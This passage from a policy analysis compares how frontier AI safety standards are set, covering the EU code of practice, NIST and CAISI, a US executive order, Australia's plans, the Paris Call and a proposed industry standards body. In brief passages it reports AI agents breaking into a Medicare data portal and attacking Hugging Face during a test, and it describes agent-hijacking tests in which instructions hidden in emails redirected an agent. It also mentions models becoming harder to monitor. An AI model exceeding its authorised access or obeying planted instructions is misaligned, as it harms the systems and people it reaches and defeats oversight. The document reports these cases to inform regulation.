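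Reinterpreting a rule in this way is much faster than redrafting it. However, the taskforce consists of the AI Office and the companies that signed the code, so the other groups that commented on the drafts have no seat. They had limited say when the experts wrote the code and have less now that the AI Office is deciding what it means. The AI Office also cannot use a meeting to add a new duty to the code, only to clarify a vague commitment.

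The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) shows how much the experts left unclear. It analyses the wording, context and purpose of Commitment 8, which requires a company to decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides independent assurance. The report, which includes a checklist for companies, came out on 28 October, more than 15 months after the code.

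### What has the Commission enforced?

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. On 24 August the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, describes the earlier supervision as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By August the office expected companies either to have signed the voluntary code or to comply with its three chapters in another way, so the code had become the practical point of comparison even for companies that did not sign.

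In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, which ones affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

That month, three civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow these questions with stronger measures if needed, including fining companies and removing models from the market. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies report about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those reports. The AI Office has begun to look for ways to do this. The European Commission's *Call for participants* sought experts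 for a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk.

It is too soon to judge whether the code makes models safer. Two of its best-known signatories had serious incidents in 2026, but nobody knows how many incidents would have happened without the code.

### Where did the speed come from, and what did it cost?

Keeping the drafting group small probably saved the most time. Its thirteen members could rewrite a section without asking national delegations to vote on it or having to resolve sustained opposition. They substantially restructured the code in the five weeks between the first and second drafts, which is less time than a single round of comments normally takes at ISO.

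The legal deadline also mattered, but it cannot fully explain the difference, because JTC 21 had one too. In both cases, the Commission could threaten to write the rules itself. But the experts' timetable was tied to the date the duties would take effect, which the EU kept, unlike the date for high-risk systems.

The experts could also turn common features of existing company policies into commitments. Several of the companies covered by the safety chapter already had policies for managing severe risks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. JTC 21 had much less established practice to draw on, so a panel of experts would probably also have needed longer to do that committee's task.

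One disadvantage of building on company policies is that current industry practice becomes the natural starting point. If every company uses a weak test, the experts have no better example to copy and must persuade companies to accept something new. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the code also leaves providers considerable discretion over how to meet their commitments. The experts saved time by leaving choices open, but some of that time has since gone into the taskforce's meetings and the Commission's guidance.

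The main drawback was that both industry and civil society groups objected to the code. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reports that industry groups mostly found it too restrictive, while civil society groups thought the experts had deferred to technology companies. Complaints from both sides do not prove that the text struck the right balance. Dissatisfied charities could only leave the process, while dissatisfied companies could weaken the whole code by refusing to sign it.

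The two members of the European Parliament who lead its working group on the AI Act welcomed the final version of the code as timely and practical, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*. Eight current and former members had earlier expressed "great concern" about the treatment of fundamental rights.

The EU has since used the same method to write a second code quickly, this time on marking and labelling AI-generated content. Six independent experts wrote it with input from more than 180 stakeholders, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes transparency on AI content with landmark labelling Code*. They published a first draft in December 2025 and finished in June 2026, before the labelling rules took effect on 2 August 2026.

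The labelling code also became less strict during drafting. National Law Review's *AI-Generated Content in the European Union* lists several measures that went from mandatory to optional. One was forensic detection, which looks for signs of AI generation in content that carries no mark. According to the code, this technology is not yet mature enough to meet the Act's requirements, so the experts had a technical reason to relax the measure. Consultation can correct an unrealistic rule or weaken a good one, and outsiders need to see the reasons for a change to tell which happened.

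The companies' power to refuse will matter again when the AI Office revises the general-purpose code. If a new version required outside testers to examine every advanced model before release, a current signatory could reject it and offer the Commission another way to comply. Since July 2026 the Commission can no longer give the code general validity, so it would have to judge the alternative on its merits.

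## Should a government body set the standards itself?

The experts who wrote the EU's code of practice needed AI companies to sign it, so companies could weaken it by not signing. A government with the right legal powers can make a standard binding without companies' agreement, demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses. In the United States, though, most federal standards work on AI has come from an agency that cannot make anyone follow its guidance.

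### What can officials do that a committee cannot?

Officials answer to elected politicians, so a government body has a better claim than a committee of engineers to decide how much risk the public should bear.

Governments also hold knowledge that they cannot safely share. To test whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent, an evaluator has to know which steps are difficult, and a public committee could not discuss them in detail. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release for national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm DWT (2026).

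Legal powers matter most when a company would rather keep quiet. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, according to the Australian Computer Society's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

The main argument against government standards is that binding rules take a long time to make. A US agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, take comments, respond to the important ones and then defend the result if someone sues. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office found that the federal workplace safety agency had taken more than seven years, on average, to issue a significant standard. The fastest took 15 months and the slowest 19 years. Rules for a handful of AI developers might take less time than rules for every factory in the country,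 but those developers can afford to sue.

Governments also struggle to hire people who understand frontier models, because AI companies pay them more. Prins Ralson, the computer society's chief executive, asked about Australia's plans for testing AI models, "Where are those people in the plan?"

Political control is harder to judge. A public mandate entitles an elected government to change its priorities, but a developer has less reason to reorganise its safety work around a standard that the next election may overturn. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI on his first day back in office (Lewis Brisbois, *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*). In June 2025 his administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI, and a month later, in its AI Action Plan, it called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity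 and climate change from its guidance on AI risk.

### How long does NIST take?

In a law that took effect in January 2021, Congress told NIST to write a framework for managing AI risks. NIST asked the public for ideas that July, published a concept paper and two drafts, held workshops, and released the AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023. It received about 400 sets of comments on the drafts from more than 240 organisations. NIST's staff decided what to keep, so none of these organisations could block the text.

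The framework took 18 months from the first request for ideas, as long as ISO's shortest planning track and about twice as long as the EU's experts needed for their code. The framework, which has four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), is also less demanding than the code. It is voluntary and sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be.

ChatGPT came out two months before NIST finished its AI Risk Management Framework, so the framework contained little about the systems that soon worried people most. In October 2023, President Biden ordered NIST to write a supplement on generative AI within 270 days, and NIST published it on time in July 2024. A government body can therefore publish guidance in nine months if the guidance is voluntary and builds on an existing framework.

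CAISI and its predecessor have worked on more specific problems, including agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows them. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute described tests on an agent that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest attack in an existing public test succeeded 11 per cent of the time. Testers then designed new attacks for that model, and the best of these succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The agent would have met a standard that required passing the public test, even though a determined attacker could usually hijack it.

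A body that runs tests itself can find such weaknesses and change its advice without waiting for a committee. In January 2026 CAISI published draft guidance on running automated benchmark tests of language models, and asked companies and researchers how to secure AI agents. The following month it started an initiative on standards for agents. These documents help testers avoid mistakes, such as comparing scores that two laboratories produced in different ways, but they do not define which scores are good enough to release a model.

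### Can officials speed up a consensus committee?

NIST's "zero drafts" project, which began in March 2025, combines government drafting with consensus. NIST collects ideas from anyone who wants to contribute, and its staff turn them into a preliminary text. NIST then offers that text to a private standards organisation, whose members can change or reject it. In 2025 NIST published outlines on documenting datasets and models and on testing AI systems.

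NIST consults the people who comment on a zero draft, but they cannot block it, unlike members of the committee that receives the draft, which works by consensus. A charity that cannot afford three years of ISO meetings can send NIST one set of comments and influence the text before the committee debates it. However, NIST cannot promise that the committee will keep what the charity asked for.

Starting with a good draft could save a working group months, but it would not shorten the ballots or other steps that follow agreement in the committee. Other countries may object to starting from an American text, since the first draft usually determines which questions negotiators discuss. The approach is most promising for subjects such as documentation, where committees mainly lack time and expertise, and a better draft will not settle disagreements about acceptable risk.

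### Can the European Commission write the rules if standards fail?

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications", which give companies the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. The Commission must first ask the European standards organisations for a standard. It can then write specifications if they refuse the request, miss the deadline, ignore part of the request, or deal inadequately with fundamental rights. It cannot do so if a standard on the subject is already cited in the Official Journal or is likely to be within a reasonable time.

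The Commission must consult an advisory forum that includes companies, civil society, academics and the standards organisations, but the forum cannot block a draft specification. Representatives of the member states vote on the draft, and a large enough majority can block it. If the Official Journal later cites a suitable standard, the Commission must repeal its specification. A company may depart from a specification if it shows that its solution is equally good.

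JTC 21 missed its deadlines, and in April 2025 the Commission said it was ready to step in. There is no public sign that it has adopted a common specification for AI, and the EU postponed the high-risk rules instead. To write a specification, the Commission would need people who could specify a test of robustness, and its officials had blamed JTC 21's delays on a shortage of such people. The phrase "within a reasonable time" is also a difficulty, because as long as JTC 21 keeps promising drafts, the standards organisations can argue that the Commission should wait.

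In October 2026, the Commission could not use Article 41 for general-purpose models. The article also covers duties for these models, but the Commission can use it only after requesting standards for them, which it had not done.

The Commission was slow to use a similar power for medical devices. The EU adopted its law on diagnostic tests in April 2017. The Commission issued common specifications for the highest-risk tests, such as those that screen blood donations for HIV, in July 2022, more than a month after the law began to apply. This is a single case from another industry, but it suggests that officials may not be faster than the committee they replace.

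### A classified test for American models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that gives the US government a way to examine some AI models before their release. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to set up two things.

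A classified process measures how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Under a separate voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets that definition. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners.

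The 30 days therefore come before a limited release to selected organisations, which may come well before the public release. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted only 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Under the order, this arrangement cannot be read as authorising compulsory licensing or mandatory approval before release, and developers can decline to take part without violating the order.

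The definition depends only on cyber capabilities. It would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon, although CAISI could still test that model under its separate agreements. The order also lets the NSA decide the threshold, while NIST only advises through the Secretary of Commerce.

The test is secret, so it is not a published standard. Secrecy stops developers from training their models on the questions, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold is sensible or whether officials apply it in the same way to every company. The government could reduce this problem by publishing the test's method and the types of capability it measures, while keeping the questions secret. The order lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves the choice to the officials.

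The US government had also been acting without settled standards. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes two interventions in the summer of 2026 that restricted or delayed access to frontier models, one involving Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and the other OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and calls this "improvised regulation". Improvising lets officials act within days, but companies cannot prepare for unwritten requirements.

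### Australia changes its mind twice

In December 2025, Australia's government shelved ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI that it had been considering for more than a year (Johnson, 2025, *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*). The country continued to rely on voluntary documents such as its 2024 AI safety standard. On 15 July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that he would legislate after all, which the law firm White & Case's *Australian AI Update* calls a significant shift.

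A new Office of AI in the prime minister's department will draft the "Australian AI Standards", and the government expects to introduce the legislation in early 2027, according to ACS's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. These standards are laws that cover much more than safety, including the energy use of data centres and payment for Australian creative work.

The government added the safety plan on 10 November 2026, after the Medicare breach. Piper Alderman list six duties for frontier AI companies. They would have to:

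- keep security controls in place throughout development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- report incidents to the government rapidly
- publish a safety and security framework
- respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". Officials told ACS that the Australian AI Safety Institute, which is part of the industry department, would carry out the independent assessments. The plan therefore gives drafting, testing and enforcement to three different public bodies. That could protect the testers from pressure to find a violation or to overlook one. But the regulator would depend on another department for the technical evidence it needs to impose a fine.

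The government has not provided most of the important details, including a starting date and definitions of a frontier company, a serious risk and a reportable incident. The last of the six duties could have the most effect on how quickly the rules can change. If parliament lets the regulator or the institute update technical requirements, the rules could change within months, but if each change needs a new act, they will change as slowly as any other law.

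Australia's record also supports both sides of the argument about political control. The government dropped mandatory rules and revived them about seven months later, which gave companies good reason to doubt either decision. But when an AI agent broke into a public website, ministers responded within two months of learning about it with a plan for compulsory reporting, which a standards committee would have had no power to impose.

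### Would an aviation agency work for AI?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a US agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that would have the power from its first day to block a model's release, according to Axios. The FAA sets safety requirements for aircraft and certifies designs, and airlines may not carry passengers in an uncertified aircraft. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would start with voluntary reviews by an industry-funded body under federal supervision.

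Aviation is a mixed precedent. The FAA can compel manufacturers to prove that a design is safe, but it has never had enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to do some of the checks. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, a congressional investigation in 2020 strongly criticised the FAA's oversight of Boeing. An AI agency would probably face a worse shortage of specialists, and it would lack aviation's decades of accident data and well-tested engineering rules.

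Anthropic has since shared a draft bill with members of Congress that gives the government less power than Amodei's comparison suggests. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), large developers would test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill.

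To block a model, the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model, and the bill would override some state laws on AI safety.

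Requiring a judge's approval protects companies from a hasty or politically motivated ban, which is a reasonable concern given how often policy has changed. But it also delays action, and the judge would have to assess technical evidence about a model that few people outside the company understand. The high damage threshold is harder to defend, because by the time the department could prove a risk of that size, it might have very little time to act.

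Other proposals would have officials do more of the technical work. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer's Stop Rogue AI Act, which would direct NIST to develop and maintain standards for using AI agents securely. Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would create a testing and verification process led by NIST. Both would add to the work of NIST, which has so far relied on companies' cooperation.

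None of these proposals was law at the start of December 2026, and bills that Congress has not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. A law creating an AI agency would therefore need either the president's agreement or the votes of many Republicans. Anthropic's text is an early, private draft, so it is further from becoming law than the bills already introduced.

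| Arrangement | Who writes the requirements | Who can stop them | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI framework | NIST staff, after public comment | NIST's political superiors | 18 months from the first request for ideas |
| NIST's supplement on generative AI | NIST staff, after public comment | NIST's political superiors | 9 months from the president's order |
| EU common specifications | The Commission, after consulting a forum | A large enough majority of member states | No sign of one for AI; about five years for high-risk diagnostic tests |
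| Australian AI Standards | Office of AI, then parliament | Parliament | Announced July 2026, with legislation due in early 2027 |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Congress sets the duties; developers write their safety plans | Congress or a presidential veto | Not yet law |

### AI safety institutes as standard-setters

A national standard has limited reach because a developer can release the same model in many countries. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposes that government AI safety institutes cooperate on common standards. These institutes employ technical experts, already work with each other, and can bring together companies and researchers in their own countries. Unlike ISO and IEC, they do not depend on selling standards, so they could publish theirs for free.

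The paper compares three groups of countries. The first is the 11 original signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, including the United States, the EU, the United Kingdom and Japan. The second is built around agreement between the United States and China. The third, and widest, has the same members as the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI.

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
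|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| United States and China, perhaps with the Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| Globally inclusive | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, is a poor example for the widest group. The paper notes that NIST considers interpretability in need of more basic research before anyone standardises it, yet the paper assigns it to the group with the least expertise and the slowest procedure. Incident plans suit the United States and China better, because the two countries can agree on whom to call in an emergency without revealing how their models work.

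The ratings are judgments made before any of these groups had written a standard. They are plausible, but they measure legitimacy mainly by how many countries and interests take part. A safety threshold set by 11 governments would leave out most of the world, but people elsewhere might still prefer it to none if it worked. The ratings also depend on the Seoul group staying together.

OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested a stronger international arrangement, which Axios compares to the International Atomic Energy Agency. A forum led by the United States would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and countries that did not comply could lose access to frontier models and markets. This would make the standards enforceable abroad, but it would also leave other countries dependent on a forum led by the country that makes most of the products it certifies.

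### What did governments promise in Paris?

Governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by France on 9 November 2026. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), "common technical standards, evaluation tools and methodologies" would support the framework and keep up with the models' capabilities. The signatories also agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to create a shared public repository.

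The declaration names no body to write the standards, sets no deadline and does not explain how signatories would settle a disagreement. Companies must comply with safety standards that their "competent national authorities" set or recognise, so two countries could recognise different ones. The promise of a common format for results is the most achievable, because it does not require agreement about acceptable risk. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the declaration contains no shared risk limits and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticised it as too weak.

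Official lists of the signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's list, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. According to Canada's page, the declaration remains open to new endorsements, so these three countries may have joined after the meeting. Both lists include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Hugging Face, but only Canada's includes the Japanese company Sakana AI. The text also varies slightly, as the Canadian version omits verification, which the French and Dutch versions list among the urgent priorities.

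The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, reports that no official EU representatives took part. The longer Dutch list includes only four of the 11 Seoul signatories: Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom. The Paris group therefore lacks both the governments with the most power over frontier developers and the broad membership that might make up for their absence.

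Technical cooperation could still go further than the signed declaration. The declaration gives a role to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government AI institutes and began in 2024 with the United States and the EU among its founding members. Its experts could agree on how to run and report a test without a treaty between their governments. Each government would then have to decide whether developers must use the test.

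## Should the AI companies run a shared standards authority?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning their own body to set safety standards for the kind of models they build. They took the idea from American finance, where brokers pay for their regulator, FINRA, and hold some of the seats on its board. FINRA answers to a government agency, but the AI companies' body reportedly would not.

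### How FINRA regulates brokers

FINRA writes and enforces rules for Wall Street, watches the markets for manipulation and insider trading, licenses securities professionals and resolves disputes (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). It is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. Larger firms generally pay more, because the fees depend partly on a firm's revenue, trading and number of licensed employees. A firm cannot avoid the fees by leaving, because federal law requires almost every broker that deals with the public to belong.

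The board includes people from the industry and "public governors" from outside it, and the public governors must be in the majority. Member firms elect some of the industry governors. Small, medium and large firms have separate seats, so the biggest firms can't fill all the elected seats.

FINRA's staff usually publish a proposed rule change and take comments before the board approves a text. FINRA must then send the text to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that supervises FINRA. The SEC publishes it for more comments and normally has 45 days to decide, though it can take up to 240 days over a contested proposal. Some minor changes take effect at once, but the SEC can suspend them. Brokers and investors can usually comment twice, but only the board and the SEC can block a rule.

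FINRA's enforcement staff bring cases against members before a panel, normally a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. The panel can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and can bar a person from working as a broker. The loser can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington decided that even this much supervision may not be enough. FINRA had tried to expel the firm Alpine Securities through a fast procedure that would have closed its business before the SEC could review the decision. The court temporarily stopped the expulsion because a private body that uses government power probably has to remain under a government agency's control. An AI authority with legal power over developers could face the same objection.

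### What Hassabis proposed

Demis Hassabis was running Google DeepMind when he published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July 2026. He gave up that job in August and is now DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). In the framework, he asked the United States to establish a "Standards Body" under federal oversight. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who let anyone download their models. He did not specify how many seats each group would have or who would appoint the members.

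AI companies would probably provide most of the body's funding. Hassabis thought it would need the money to hire leading engineers and pay for large-scale tests.

The body would choose a set of benchmarks and count any model that scored above certain thresholds as "Frontier-class". It would call the model's developer a "Frontier Lab" and encourage it to publish technical details, protect its systems, vet key staff and spend enough on safety research. The scheme would apply to open and closed models from any country. Models below the thresholds, including most from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

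At first, Frontier Labs would voluntarily share their models with the body for up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs of deception and attempts to get around safety controls. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help with national security tests. If the process proved "effective and robust", developers could release a frontier model in the US only if it passed.

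Hassabis did not explain who would decide whether the process had proved effective, or what a model would have to do to pass. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a company could submit a model two days before release and still meet the voluntary terms. A compulsory version would need a minimum period and probably an act of Congress.

The body would update its tests "perhaps quarterly to start" and replace any that had become too easy. If models' time horizons doubled every four months, the horizons would grow about 1.7-fold between quarterly updates, compared with 512-fold during a three-year ISO project. The labs would help develop the early tests, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them secret.

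FINRA's procedure would make that schedule difficult to meet if the supervisor had to approve every new test. If a contested update took 240 days to approve, the next two could come due before it was approved. The supervisor could avoid this by approving the rules for choosing tests and letting the body choose the tests, though it would then have less control over how demanding the tests were.

### How the supervisor disappeared

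Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal for a similar body, developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy thought the industry and the administration could soon agree on one (*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Council on Foreign Relations).

Other technology companies were less keen. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026). On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body that would develop Hassabis's idea (AFP, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026).

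Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the fullest public summary of that report (in Chinese), the White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. If this is right, the companies decided to continue without supervision, but they did not choose to escape it.

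SAFA would reportedly support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. The government's CAISI already does this, but some members doubted that it had enough resources.

The Information attributed all of these details to unnamed sources, and Stan noted that The Next Web had not independently verified them.

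| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| OpenAI is working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body | OpenAI said so on 15 September 2026 |
| The body would have a mixed board, industry money and a review of up to 30 days | Hassabis's own proposal, which the other companies may change |
| The White House drafted an order for a supervised body, then dropped the effort | Unnamed sources |
| SAFA would launch by early 2027 without government oversight | Unnamed sources |
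| SAFA would set rules on testing, incident reports and auditors | Unnamed sources |
| Candidates to lead or advise it include former officials of both parties and the head of METR | Unnamed sources, who said that some had not been approached |

The companies have not publicly confirmed that SAFA had launched by early December 2026. One news aggregator reported a launch in October, but this is weak evidence because three large companies would have had strong reason to announce it.

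### What did the companies sign at the White House?

On 29 September 2026, five days after The Information's report, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

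The accord had no detailed timetable until officials met the signatories on 3 December. The White House said each company had agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' summary of its statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By the same date, each company would announce how it planned to check that its models do not enter other computer systems in unexpected ways. "Minimum internal standards" for these controls should be in place by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

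An auditor could therefore start work a month before the company has the standards the auditor is supposed to check. If each company also writes its own standards, two companies could pass their audits while doing very different things. A shared body could write one set of requirements and decide which auditors are competent, two of the jobs that SAFA would reportedly take on.

The accord covers more companies than SAFA, including two whose leaders had opposed a supervised body. It may have wide support partly because it requires little, since a company that misses a date breaks no law. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios article, reported no new laws and no real enforcement in the 11 weeks after the heads of the leading AI companies first called for a slower pace in September. Several states have their own laws on frontier AI, as Tam's *United States* points out, but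 the federal government still relied mostly on voluntary safeguards in late November.

### What could the companies do better than anyone else?

People who build frontier models know things outsiders don't, such as which training methods remove a dangerous ability and which only hide it. Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom had advised the NSA and NIST on AI, agree that the expertise needed to test these models has increasingly moved into private companies. A committee without the companies' engineers might write a test that every company knows how to pass.

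The companies can also afford the work. METR's investigation of a single incident at OpenAI used model access worth about $400,000. If a body tested ten models a year and each needed the same amount, access would cost $4 million a year, before staff pay. Google could easily cover that, but most charities would struggle to.

A body with three founders could start quickly because it would not need a law, a treaty or the votes of 45 countries. But the same companies already belong to a joint safety organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum has published guidance on evaluating and managing risks and helped to pay for safety research. In 2025, it got its members to agree to share information about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities.

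The forum's record shows that competitors can cooperate on technical questions within months. The record is less encouraging about rules, because the forum cannot make members follow its guidance or fine those that don't. 李 reports that one person who had worked with the forum was sceptical about SAFA, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating another organisation.

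OpenAI has also helped found the Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, Appia will turn international standards and established frameworks into practical criteria for assessors. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to assess its risks, and an Appia specification might list the evidence an assessor should ask to see. Appia is too new to have a useful record. Its method would suit a company that wants to show the same evidence to several customers or governments, but its criteria can be only as demanding as the standards they are based on.

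The same OpenAI page lists nine standards bodies and similar groups that the company has helped to found or takes part in, including the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI. The experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed had described OpenAI as largely absent from traditional standards organisations, so that has at least partly changed. SAFA would need to offer something these nine groups lack, most obviously the power to make members comply.

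### Would the companies be marking their own work?

A company that helps write a safety test has a reason to prefer one that its next model will pass. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that developers' expertise should inform the rules but wants the government to make the final decision. It points out that developers have weakened some of their own safety commitments over the past year and have allegedly reinterpreted others.

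Industry money could cause the same problem even if the staff are independent. Nguyen and colleagues compare it to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that sold mortgage bonds paid the agencies that rated the bonds and could take their business elsewhere, and many bonds with the highest rating later failed. An AI company could put similar pressure on an authority that depends on three large donors, because the authority might lose a third of its income if one of them left.

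Hassabis included several safeguards against this. His board would have independent experts, the body would eventually keep its tests secret from the labs, and outside auditors would help with the assessments. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Elon Musk suggested that competing companies test one another's models before release. A competitor would have a strong motive to find faults, but it would also have a motive to exaggerate them and would learn a great deal about an unreleased product.

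SAFA could adopt all of Hassabis's safeguards except federal oversight, but the others depend on that oversight more than they might seem to. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies and compared them to the officials who oversee banks. Karpf (2026) replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that those officials have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. A broker that FINRA expels generally can't go on dealing with the public, but a developer that SAFA expelled could release its model the same day.

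The American nuclear industry shows what can make voluntary membership work. After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations within nine months. It inspects their plants and gives each company a confidential assessment. The companies had good reason to take part, because another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. A federal regulator could also shut an unsafe plant, and the companies' insurer later required membership. AI companies face a similar risk from each other's accidents, but they mostly lack a regulator with that power or an insurer with that requirement.

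The authority would also need to see models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a review in the last 30 days before release could have come too late to prevent it. In finance, FINRA and its predecessor regularly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage, but FINRA later argued that his fraud took place in an advisory business it had no authority to inspect. Government supervision can fail too, since the SEC had that authority and missed the fraud.

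Leaders of the companies now accept much of this criticism. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, set out principles for legislation. These include risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and government power to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", Ya Libnan reported. Hassabis said on 4 December that deep questions about AI's impact "cannot be left to technologists alone", according to The National.

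These statements make SAFA look like a temporary arrangement until Congress acts, which would be easier to defend than a permanent one. But with SAFA in place, Congress might see less need to act. The founders could reduce this risk by committing in writing to hand SAFA's work to a public supervisor if one is created, or by setting an end date for its mandate.

### Could the authority shut out competitors?

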